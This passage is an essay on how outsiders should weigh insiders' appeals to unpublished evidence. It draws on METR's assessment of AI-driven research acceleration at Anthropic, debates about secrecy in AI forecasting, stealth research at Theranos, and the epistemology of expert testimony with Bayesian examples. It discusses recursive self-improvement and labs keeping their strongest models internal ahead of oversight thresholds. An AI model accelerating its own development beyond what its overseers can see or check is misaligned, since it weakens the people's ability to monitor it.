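Anthropic had addressed the question in a risk report in February. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

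In June Anthropic published figures on how much of its code its models were writing. Gary Marcus could not check them, but in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* he accepted that the progress was real. He argued that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control", and thought that AI able to do anything a person can do would still require new ideas. A critic without access can always make this kind of objection, because it is about what follows from a result, not the result itself.

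The argument sharpened on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him attributing recent advances mainly to "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". The same month, Anthropic released an index of how far it had automated its research. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. AI led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work.

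Anthropic took the scale for this index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can study the scale, but they can't see the work to rate it themselves, so they can't tell whether a stricter rater would have arrived at 26% or 10%.

Even if the index is accurate, it does not measure how much faster research is going. Suppose 26% of the work means 26% of the working time, and Claude does that share instantly but gives no help with the rest. The remaining 74% takes as long as before, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. In this simple model, any larger speedup must come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

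Anthropic gave separate estimates of speed in the system cards it publishes with its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) Outsiders could compare such claims with the scores of released models, but Mowshowitz, who believed in the acceleration, concedes that on public models alone one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

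### What METR found inside Anthropic

By then METR was already working inside Anthropic, where it spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. It published its findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it, which included test scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in training, figures on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

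METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a right answer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, held with much less confidence, was that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

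The main public evidence is a graph of an index that combines Anthropic's models' scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how steeply Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in its card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its higher figure to the inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released.

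So the unreleased models raised the estimate only a little, but they made it harder to argue that Mythos had been a single jump, because the trend stayed steep afterward. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models under codenames. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the next in August or September and the last in September or October. The July model was still unreleased when METR published at least three months later, a slightly longer gap than Shlegeris's 2.5 months. This also fits his forecast that a lab speeding up its own research would keep its best models internal, though one company over one summer is weak evidence.

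The philosopher Toby Ord challenged the graph. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarizes his objection, Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. To use invented numbers, if a lab's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, the ratio of the new rate to the old would be 1.9. If 5 of those 19 points came from one exceptionally large run, the other 14 would give a ratio of 1.4, the figure Ord reached for Anthropic.

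Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. This is an appeal to unpublished work, but it is better supported than most. METR had already stated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and had published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Ord's 1.4 remains a fair reading of the graph. A reader who trusts METR's judgement has some reason to favour a higher figure, but not to treat Ord's as refuted.

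Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off. Either reason could justify withholding the methods, but it is not obvious that either requires withholding the size of the effect. However, METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away sensitive information.

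Outsiders could test part of the finding. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic may only have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli looked into this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and ended up convinced.

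Access to the records also showed that the staff's own impressions were unreliable. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An employee who reports such a gain may be sincere but could still be badly wrong about how fast the company's models are improving, so the case for trusting insiders is much stronger when they have seen measurements.

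METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. The difference mattered because Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI had doubled the company's rate of progress. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report.

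If the 1.97 estimate was right, the public sentence was true, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. People inside Anthropic had the more informative estimate in August, and the public got it in November. This is again a lead of two or three months, which might have been longer if Anthropic had not invited METR's review.

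The findings changed the minds of some well-informed outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt now said that he had been seriously wrong. Mowshowitz was surprised that they had not expected this. He argued that people with inside information had been saying loudly that the situation was grim, and that others should have assumed this was the normal reaction to seeing that information. On this question, an outsider who believed the more alarmed insiders would have made a better forecast than several experts who reasoned from public evidence. But the outsider would have needed to choose the right insiders, since the company's own public report pointed to a lower figure.

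Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. 80,000 Hours reports that the company said in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it had now crossed its line, judging by its current pace and what it expected of its next models. Later in November, OpenAI published a record of how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and called on other labs to do the same, as Mowshowitz noted in a weekly newsletter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If other labs follow, outsiders will be able to watch for a change of pace without waiting for the models themselves, though they will still have to trust each lab's measurements.

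## The critics' case for giving such appeals little or no weight

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". (In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.) She described an AI organisation that said AGI was probably coming in the next 20 years and that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, because anyone who heard them could use them to build AGI sooner. Taylor did not name the organisation, but one commenter guessed that she meant MIRI.

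An organisation that forecasts a serious danger can cite that danger as a reason to withhold its evidence, which protects the forecast from scrutiny. If the forecast is right, it is important enough to need a defence, but outsiders who ask for the evidence are asking for something the organisation considers harmful to share.

### How incentives could produce the claim anyway

Taylor argued that people who work on AI are under pressure to say that AGI is near, whether or not it is. A group that fears a rival company or a foreign power will soon build AGI carelessly can argue that it must build AGI first and discuss its strategy in private. Taylor thought these fears generally rested on scary stories, with little evidence. The fears also imply a moral claim to resources, since people who are about to save everyone from a disaster ought to have the money to do it. A group that expects AGI in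 a century has a much weaker claim on donors.

Researchers can agree on a wrong answer even when all of them are honest. Suppose ten research groups make honest guesses about when AGI will arrive, ranging from 10 years to 100, and donors fund only the three with the shortest guesses. A few years later, every group still working sincerely believes that AGI is near. They would agree just as firmly if the right answer were 80 years. If the three groups had published their reasons, other people could have checked them for mistakes.

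One commenter disliked the words "lie" and "scam" for what might be honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He noted that a writer who calls people liars can later retreat to the mild claim that everyone has biases. Taylor replied that she didn't know how aware Bernie Madoff was that he was lying, but she did know that he ran a pyramid scheme. Another commenter added that Charles Ponzi started with a plausible idea for a profitable trade and, when he learned it would not work, may have been desperately trying to convince himself that he could still repay his investors. These are fair examples of how a scheme can go further than the person running it intended. But investors in such schemes find out when the money runs out, while a forecast about AGI can go decades without a comparable test.

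Taylor also said that she would have written a substantially different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had merit, so incentives were not her only reason for doubt. A person's claim is weaker evidence if he has an incentive to make it, but the incentive is not evidence that the claim is false. To judge whether the claim about AGI was false, Taylor relied on her own assessment of the technical arguments, and she could not assess any that the organisation had kept secret.

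### The comparison with nuclear weapons

A MIRI employee, who stressed that he was giving his own opinion, defended secrecy by comparing AGI to the atomic bomb. He wrote that before anyone had built a bomb, openly discussing whether one was possible would have had downsides, and scientists were sensible to be secretive about it. Someone might likewise expect AGI soon because two existing technologies seem to fit together, and saying so in public may lead somebody to combine them. The employee admitted that this kind of secrecy has a drawback, because somebody else may already have tried the combination and found that it doesn't work. He thought private discussion would bring out many such facts.

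He also worried that secrecy distorts public debate. Suppose a researcher won't discuss biological weapons in public for fear of helping terrorists, and a critic then writes that such weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures waste money. The researcher can't reply by publishing instructions for killing thousands of people, so readers see a confident critic and no answer, even if the critic is badly wrong.

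Taylor accepted that there are often good reasons to hide the technical details of a dangerous technology, but thought it unwise to hide strategy, because the people most likely to do something stupid are those with mistaken strategic beliefs. The MIRI employee answered that a strategy can reveal details. The United States, he wrote, justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, though the figures plainly didn't support this. The Soviet Union inferred that the shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when that use became known. If there had been a secret use, Soviet engineers might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't.

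His example shows how much a rival can learn just from knowing that someone has a secret. It also weakens his argument, because the Soviet planners wrongly assumed that the Americans had hidden reasons and built a spacecraft based on that assumption.

Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an insider would publish his probabilities for when AGI will arrive, and say what share of his confidence comes from technical ideas he won't reveal and what share from general reasoning that he will. This would have very little downside, and a critic would at least know how much of the case he could examine. The same commenter argued that without public discussion, researchers make more mistakes, waste time reconstructing one another's arguments, and find it harder to coordinate, and outsiders think less of them. He added that the more likely an idea is to be wrong, the less harm publishing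 it does. The MIRI employee mostly agreed, especially with this last point. An insider who defends strict secrecy about his forecast therefore has to be fairly confident in reasoning that few people have been able to criticise.

A third participant, who had no connection with MIRI, thought Taylor was being unfair to honest researchers. The participant gave the example of Alice, who really has found something dangerous and can't even explain why it is dangerous without giving it away. If outsiders assume that she is lying or rationalising, she must either reveal it or lose her reputation, and the pressure may make her research worse. Taylor replied that Alice could argue from historical cases or hypothetical situations, or show the material to someone both sides trust. If she refuses to do any of this, Taylor thought, she might still be right, but that is so unlikely that she deserves the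 damage to her reputation. Taylor thought the habits of a clique were a more likely alternative explanation than plain selfishness.

### Bias in the other direction

The commenter who had objected to the word "scam" also complained, more broadly, that Taylor had described only the pressures that lead people to expect AGI soon. He felt that someone could write an equally compelling essay "proving" bias towards late forecasts, or towards either American political party. Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling one for the other side. She had cited a survey in which, according to one commenter, 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, within ten years. Her critic pointed out that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, and that many of those she was criticising were AI professors.

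Others disagreed about which way academics lean. One commenter thought that professors and nonprofits had even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because people who fear a new technology go to universities and think tanks for advice. Another wrote that most AI researchers expected AGI to take a long time, and cited statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. This commenter explained that many researchers worried that the field would lose credibility and funding if the excitement collapsed, as it had before.

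If pressures on both sides distort what people say, Taylor's argument is no reason to prefer the later forecasts to the earlier ones. It still supports her complaint about secrecy, because bias is harder to find in reasoning that nobody can read. The same complaint would apply to a sceptic who claimed to have private grounds for expecting AGI in 2100.

Six years later, one participant returned to the discussion and said they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. AI's enthusiasts had been right in 2019 that most people underrated it, which is embarrassing for anyone who had treated the enthusiasts' incentives as a sign that they were wrong. But the participant was talking about AI's usefulness, and added that "AGI" might have been the wrong name for what the enthusiasts saw coming. The 20-year forecast that Taylor described runs until 2039. Even if AGI arrives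 before then, outsiders will need to see the organisation's secret reasons to judge whether they were good.

### A donor's dilemma

A critic can disbelieve an insider with little consequence, but a donor has to decide where to give money. In December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its new policy, a donor who wrote an annual review of AI safety charities under the name Larks had to decide whether to keep giving to it. By his account, MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, apart from a few pieces he reviewed, and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019.

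Larks thought that some safety research probably should stay secret. But if donors fund anyone who says their work is important and must be secret, charlatans will take advantage of them. If donors refuse to fund secret work, they give researchers a financial incentive to reveal dangerous information. Larks found the situation "very awkward to deal with".

Larks suggested several other reasons why an organisation might publish nothing. Its researchers might be slacking off, or have produced nothing fit to publish. They might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they have exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. Larks did not accuse MIRI of any of these, but he thought a donor had to rule them out before treating silence as a sign of valuable work. A donor who sees no research can rule out very little.

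The self-deception he describes is the hardest of these to detect, because a self-deceived researcher will pass any test of sincerity. He isn't hiding anything that he might let slip, as a lazy or dishonest researcher would be.

Larks considered trusting the researchers' characters. He thought this would require "impeccably" moral people whose moral code donors understood, and he did not think MIRI or many other organisations met that standard. He wondered whether staff might leak news of wrongdoing while keeping the dangerous ideas secret. He also thought large donors might read the secret work and vouch for it, but he had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement.

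Larks wrote his donation decision in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. He had given to MIRI for many years and called its work groundbreaking and very hard to replace, but he said he could not in good faith give again, given its lack of disclosure. He also mentioned its large budget and reserves, and he gave to two other research groups. He was on good terms with MIRI. He had been a summer fellow there, had friends on its staff, and thanked them for the time they had spent trying to help him understand their work.

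The dilemma is weaker outside fundraising. A critic who ignores an appeal to unpublished work puts some pressure on the insider to publish, as Alice's defender feared. But the insider can say that he disagrees and can't argue the point in public, and say no more. Unlike a charity that loses its donors, he can keep working after losing an argument on a forum.

### Stealth research

Scientists in other fields have made a similar objection to companies. The best-known example is Theranos, which claimed that its machine could test for hundreds of diseases with a few drops of blood. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, pointed out that Theranos had appeared in The Wall Street Journal, Fortune and several other publications, but not in the peer-reviewed biomedical literature. Ioannidis (2015), in *Stealth research*, reported that a search of the medical database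 PubMed found only two articles by Theranos employees, neither about the company's technology. According to Dark Daily (2015), he wrote that stealth research leaves "total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted" amid possibly brilliant ideas, corporate announcements and media hype.

Ioannidis did not say that Theranos's machine failed to work. BioSpace's *JAMA Questions Theranos's Approach to Science* quotes him as saying that such companies mainly want to develop products, not report discoveries, which is an ordinary commercial motive for the silence. He later told The Stanford Daily that lawyers for Theranos had tried to get him to recant or soften his criticism. By May 2016 Theranos had voided two years of results from its machine. Simply Statistics' *Update on Theranos* (2016) mentions a doctor who sent a patient to the emergency room because of an abnormal result that the corrected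 report showed as normal.

Theranos makes silence look more damning than it usually is, because people remember the company for its fraud. Ioannidis and his colleagues later studied health start-ups with very high valuations. According to MedCity News (2019), they found that other researchers had heavily cited only 34 of 425 papers (8%) from companies that were still private, and 47 of 413 (11%) from companies that had since gone public or been sold. They concluded that stealth research was widespread. But these figures measure how much influential research the companies published, not how many of their products failed. If most start-ups publish little of note, a lack of publications does little to identify the frauds. A commenter on Taylor's essay had made a similar point, that other companies may have real AI even if some start-ups secretly use people to do what they advertise as AI.

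Companies often have a mundane reason for not publishing. Publishing does not raise a start-up's valuation, according to *Voice is the New Blood*, a study of companies that try to detect illness from people's voices, and it takes time and money that start-ups are short of. By contrast, *Metabolic profiling* reports that many companies that measure large numbers of small molecules in blood have made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy, because independent validation helps them sell and rivals can't easily copy or buy it. Not publishing is more suspicious when a company would have benefited from publishing good results. Frontier labs regularly publish benchmark scores that make their models look good, so a critic has some reason to wonder why a lab that reports a dozen such scores is withholding another that it calls impressive.

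The objection only partly applies to AI alignment. Doctors could compare a Theranos result with one from an ordinary laboratory, but no test can yet settle what AI will be like in 2039. Hidden reasoning therefore does more harm in alignment, where on some questions reasoning is most of the evidence. But Theranos had only commercial secrets to protect, while MIRI feared that its ideas could help someone build a dangerous machine. Peer review is also a less natural test in AI research, because people routinely read and criticise work that no journal has accepted. Critics can reasonably ask to see the evidence, but they have less reason to insist on journal publication.

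The motives also differ. Theranos's hidden research supported a product it was selling, while a lab employee who says internal tests show a safety method failing may be making his employer look bad, which is some reason to believe him. Taylor would presumably reply that alarming claims can also bring in money and recruits.

Salon's *Why "stealth research" is the bane of scientific inquiry* applied the objection to an AI lab. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who led Google's AI group in Seattle, had published some impressively human conversation from the company's language model LaMDA and argued that "statistics do amount to understanding". Outsiders could not use the model, and employees needed special permission to share results. In January 2022 the statistician Andrew Gelman publicly challenged him with a short list of questions, such as whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's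 eyes closed. Agüera y Arcas had not responded by the time the article was published, though Salon thought it highly likely that he had been curious enough to try the questions on LaMDA.

Salon contrasted LaMDA with OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could test. When someone asked GPT-3 whether the New York Giants or the Brooklyn Dodgers were more likely to win the World Cup, it favoured the Giants because of their home advantage and did not recognise that the question was about two defunct baseball teams. Critics could not look for similar failures in LaMDA because they had only the conversations that Google chose to release.

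Salon inferred from Google's reluctance that LaMDA was more limited than the company wanted people to think. That may have been true, but the inference is weaker than it looks, because Google's restrictions would have kept Gelman's answers private even if they were excellent. A much stronger complaint was that Agüera y Arcas had made a public claim without letting anyone test it, which did not depend on guessing how LaMDA would have done.

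### False claims and claims nobody can check

Taylor called what she saw a scam, whereas Larks stopped giving money to people whose work he admired. Critics can thus draw different conclusions when evidence is unpublished. They may decide that the evidence is weak or missing and the claim is probably false, or that the claim could well be true but shouldn't be used in a public argument until other people can examine the evidence.

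To show that the claim is probably false, a critic needs more than the fact that the insider hasn't published. The critic needs further support, such as an independent argument against the claim, a record of similar claims that failed, or a good reason to think that the insider would have published strong evidence if they had it. Incentives alone are not enough, as the participant who returned to the discussion of Taylor's essay found out.

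Critics can reject the use of an unpublished claim in a public argument simply because readers can't check it. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal's editor-in-chief makes this objection to Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which announced its first human brain implant on social media without registering the study on the usual American database or publishing a reviewed paper. The objection would stand even if the implant worked perfectly. Critics have to follow the same rule, because someone who says friends at a lab told him its new model is a disappointment is also asking readers to accept evidence they can't see.

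Excluding an appeal from the argument leaves the original criticism unanswered, but it does not make the criticism correct. The insider's word can still be rational evidence in Yudkowsky's sense, so a regulator who hears from a lab employee that a model failed an internal safety test should ask to see the test.

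## How far an outsider's belief should move

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though very few have read the studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed this among the many things he believed without having the evidence, and thought such beliefs could be rational. He reasoned that if person A has good reasons to believe something, and person B has good reasons to think that A has them, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if B could not follow A's reasoning. B needs evidence only that A has done the necessary inquiry.

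Hardwig also argued that a layman cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone he accepts as an expert, because only a person with the expert's training can judge whether the layman's objections are any good. This seems to favour the lab employee in the invented exchange, who told a professor that internal tests had gone against him. But Hardwig's layman defers because he is less competent. He could not have run or assessed the tests, and might not understand them. The professor could do all of this if the employee showed him the results, so it is secrecy that prevents him from judging them, not a lack of competence.

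Hardwig allowed that a layman may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is arguing in bad faith, or is covering for colleagues. These objections matter less between peers, who can test each other's arguments and will eventually find the bias. Peers can't test an argument that is kept secret, so even they have to ask about motives.

Scientists also rely on work they have not seen. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. But William Bugg, one of the 99, expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. The physicists could trust each other in the meantime because a check was coming, whereas an unpublished argument about AI may never be checked.

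Hardwig's oddest claim is that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for the disputed claim. They show that A knows what he is talking about, but the case for the claim is no stronger after B hears of A's evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and counts a layperson's reason for trusting an expert as evidence. I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A list of all the evidence anybody has would include the employee's test result once, and the professor's trust in him would add nothing. But the professor does not have the list, so until he can see the result himself, the employee's word gives him a reason to change his mind.

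### Choosing between experts without their arguments

Most people who read the exchange between the professor and the employee are in a worse position than either of them. They have to choose between two people who both know more than they do. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had made this choice sound blinder than it needs to be, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

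- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts' competence, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

Goldman pointed out that a novice who cannot follow the technicalities may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and may reasonably infer that the first knows more. This inference is less reliable when an insider has a secret answer, because he will look like someone who has none. A reader should therefore give less weight than usual to the impression that an insider is losing, provided that he answers well on the points he is free to discuss.

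An outsider can still see people's credentials, but these are too general to help much. The professor probably has a doctorate, as the employee does, and a doctorate in machine learning shows only that the employee could run a good experiment, not that he ran this one or interpreted the results correctly.

A novice can also still consider the experts' interests, which Goldman thought were often among the easiest things to find out. He cited a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He also warned about biases that a whole research community shares, for example when its members habitually exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. A novice who consults several members of such a community will hear the same exaggeration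 from each. This could happen among people who fear AI and among academics who have built careers on dismissing the danger.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Outsiders can still use them as long as some of an insider's earlier claims have since become public. Agreement from other experts is harder to interpret, because the experts who agree with an insider in these disputes are often his colleagues.

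### When both sides have private grounds

Some people cannot share their grounds for a belief even when they want to. In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, van Inwagen described being unable to convince David Lewis, a philosopher whose ability he greatly admired, that free will is incompatible with determinism. Lewis knew and perfectly understood every argument that van Inwagen could offer. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that was "somehow denied to Lewis" and that he did not know how to communicate.

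He admitted that this guess might be wrong. He was sure only that something justified his belief, partly because he did not want to give up every philosophical view that able people dispute. But someone with no insight could feel just as sure and reason the same way. The blog post *Reasonable Disagreement* argues on his behalf that philosophers must have beliefs they cannot communicate, because the beliefs they can communicate do not adequately explain why they disagree. They may have such beliefs, but temperament or loyalty to a teacher would also explain the disagreement.

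Van Inwagen saw that his guess would help other people as much as it helped him. If evidence can include an insight that nobody can put into words, a philosopher who claims such insights cannot be confident that religious believers lack them. An AI researcher who claims one has to accept that his critics may have one too.

In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, Feldman replies to people who defend their beliefs by citing private evidence. He imagines two honest people with equally good eyesight looking out of a window. One seems to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, and the other sees nobody there. Before they speak, each has a reasonable belief. After they talk, each knows that something is wrong with one of them, but neither has reason to think it is the other. Feldman concludes that both should suspend judgement. He argues that "evidence of evidence is evidence", so the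 same holds for private insights once each person knows that the other has one too.

This fits disputes about intuition rather well. Soares told Open Philanthropy's reviewers that MIRI had mathematical intuitions that were very hard to convey. The reviewers were professors with intuitions of their own, also formed over years of work. By Feldman's standard, each side needed some reason to think that the other's intuitions were the faulty ones. The record of solved problems that Soares hoped MIRI would build up would have been a reason to favor MIRI's.

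Another of Feldman's examples fits lab results better. Early and Late both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, but Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of dry weather. In the morning they disagree, and both are reasonable until Late mentions the second forecast. Late has no reason to compromise, having heard everything Early heard and the revised forecast too. A lab employee who knows the public research and has also seen an internal test is in a similar position. But unlike Late, who can repeat the forecast, the employee says only that the test result exists and supports his view.

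### Putting numbers on an insider's word

Bayes' rule shows how far such a statement should move a listener. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often insiders make such statements when they are right and when they are wrong.

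Suppose the professor gives a probability of 30% to the disputed claim that a certain training method fails to keep AI systems honest. His odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. He thinks an insider in the employee's position would say "we've tested this and it doesn't hold up" with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. An insider could say this even if the claim is false because the test was poor, he misread it, or he is repeating what people at his lab assume. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2, so the professor's odds double to about 0.86, which is a probability of about 46%.

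Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If insiders rarely spoke up, and the probabilities were 0.06 and 0.03, the professor would still end at 46%. An insider's reluctance to talk therefore doesn't make him more credible unless he is more reluctant when he is wrong than when he is right.

Suppose the lab then publishes the test, and the results are 20 times as probable if the method fails as if it works. The professor's odds rise to 0.43 × 20, or about 8.6, which is a probability of 90%. He has to start again from 30%, because starting from 46% would count both the test and the employee's report of it, and he would end at 94%.

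The professor does not know that seeing the data would take him to 90%, though the employee does and may find 46% insulting. If the professor were certain of it, he ought to be at 90% already. Suppose he thinks the hidden test is either strong, which would put him at 90%, or so weak that it would put him at 20%. Then a present belief of 46% means he gives the strong test a chance of about 37%. To move him further, the employee has to give him more reason to think the test is strong, for instance by describing how many runs it had and what result would have counted against the claim.

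People who start with different beliefs should end with different beliefs, even if they all treat the insider fairly. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who began at 5% rises to about 10%, and someone who began at 80% rises to about 89%.

The insider's interests affect the likelihood ratio, and Friedberg's figures suggest by how much. Suppose that both kinds of sponsor had studied equally good drugs, and that the non-profit reports were always right. Of every 100 drugs, 38 deserved an unfavourable conclusion, but the company-sponsored reports gave one to only 5. Even if all 5 were bad drugs, the other 33 bad drugs got a favourable conclusion. So a favourable report had a probability of 1 for a good drug and 33 ÷ 38, or 0.87, for a bad one, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. That would raise a reader's belief that a drug was good from 30% to 33%, whereas an unfavourable report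 would have been conclusive. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, which would weaken this comparison. But the asymmetry is still relevant when a lab announces that its model passed a test nobody else can see, or when one of its employees admits that a model failed.

### Colleagues who saw the same material

Insiders often answer a doubtful critic by adding that their colleagues agree. Goldman worked out what this is worth. The likelihood ratio for two people's agreement is the ratio for the first person's belief, multiplied by this:

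P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is false)

If the second person blindly follows the first, he will agree with probability 1 whether the first is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and his opinion adds nothing. His agreement would also add nothing if he had a 40% chance of agreeing in either case. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion adds something only if the second person would sometimes catch an error that the first had missed.

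Suppose a colleague on the employee's team has read the same internal results, shares most of the employee's assumptions, and would agree with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the colleague's agreement raises the professor's belief from 46% to about 47.5%. The professor's belief would rise to 63% if he mistook the colleague for an independent witness with a ratio of 2.

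The error of treating colleagues as independent witnesses grows quickly with their number. Ten colleagues like this one, each multiplying the professor's odds by another 1.06, would take him from 46% to about 60%, which is less than one independent witness would. Ten independent witnesses would take him to 99.9%. Even 60% is too high, because the tenth colleague would catch very little that the other nine had missed.

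A colleague who has seen the material and disagrees is far more informative. On the same figures, he would dissent with probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. The ratio is one half, which takes the professor from 46% back to 30%, where he was before the original appeal. So a critic learns more by asking whether anyone who saw the results was unconvinced than by asking how many people were convinced. He may not get an honest answer, since a lab can let the people who agree speak and hold the others to their confidentiality agreements.

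It also helps to ask whether the insider saw the evidence himself. Bird and Hills (2024) argue in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* that the division of labour in science makes it inevitable, and common, for experts to assert things they know only second-hand. There is nothing wrong with this, but labs compartmentalise information, so an employee who says "we've tested this" may be repeating what he heard in a meeting. If three employees heard it at the same meeting, their statements amount to one person's testimony, heard second-hand.

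### What silence implies

The professor also knows that the lab has not published the test, which is itself evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why silence can be very damaging. They were writing about sellers who know more about their products than their customers do, but the reasoning applies to anyone with evidence to show.

Suppose the quality of a piece of hidden evidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0, where it gives the claim no support, to 1, where it gives as much support as evidence could. Outsiders know that the holder has it. The holder wants them to think as well of it as possible, loses nothing by publishing it, and cannot fake it. If every holder kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average quality, 0.5, so anyone whose evidence was better than that would gain by publishing it. Only the worse half would stay silent,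 and outsiders would lower their estimate for silent holders to 0.25. Everyone above 0.25 would then have a reason to publish. This continues until only the holders of worthless evidence have nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders assume that any evidence kept hidden is worthless.

Critics suspect that if insiders had the argument or result they claim, they would publish it. This assumes that publishing has no drawbacks, and the insiders' whole defence is that it has some.

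In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a disclosure cost, which is whatever the holder loses by publishing. In his model, according to *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a manager releases what he knows if it is good enough to pass a threshold, and otherwise withholds it. For an insider in an AI dispute, publishing might create danger, give up a commercial advantage or take time.

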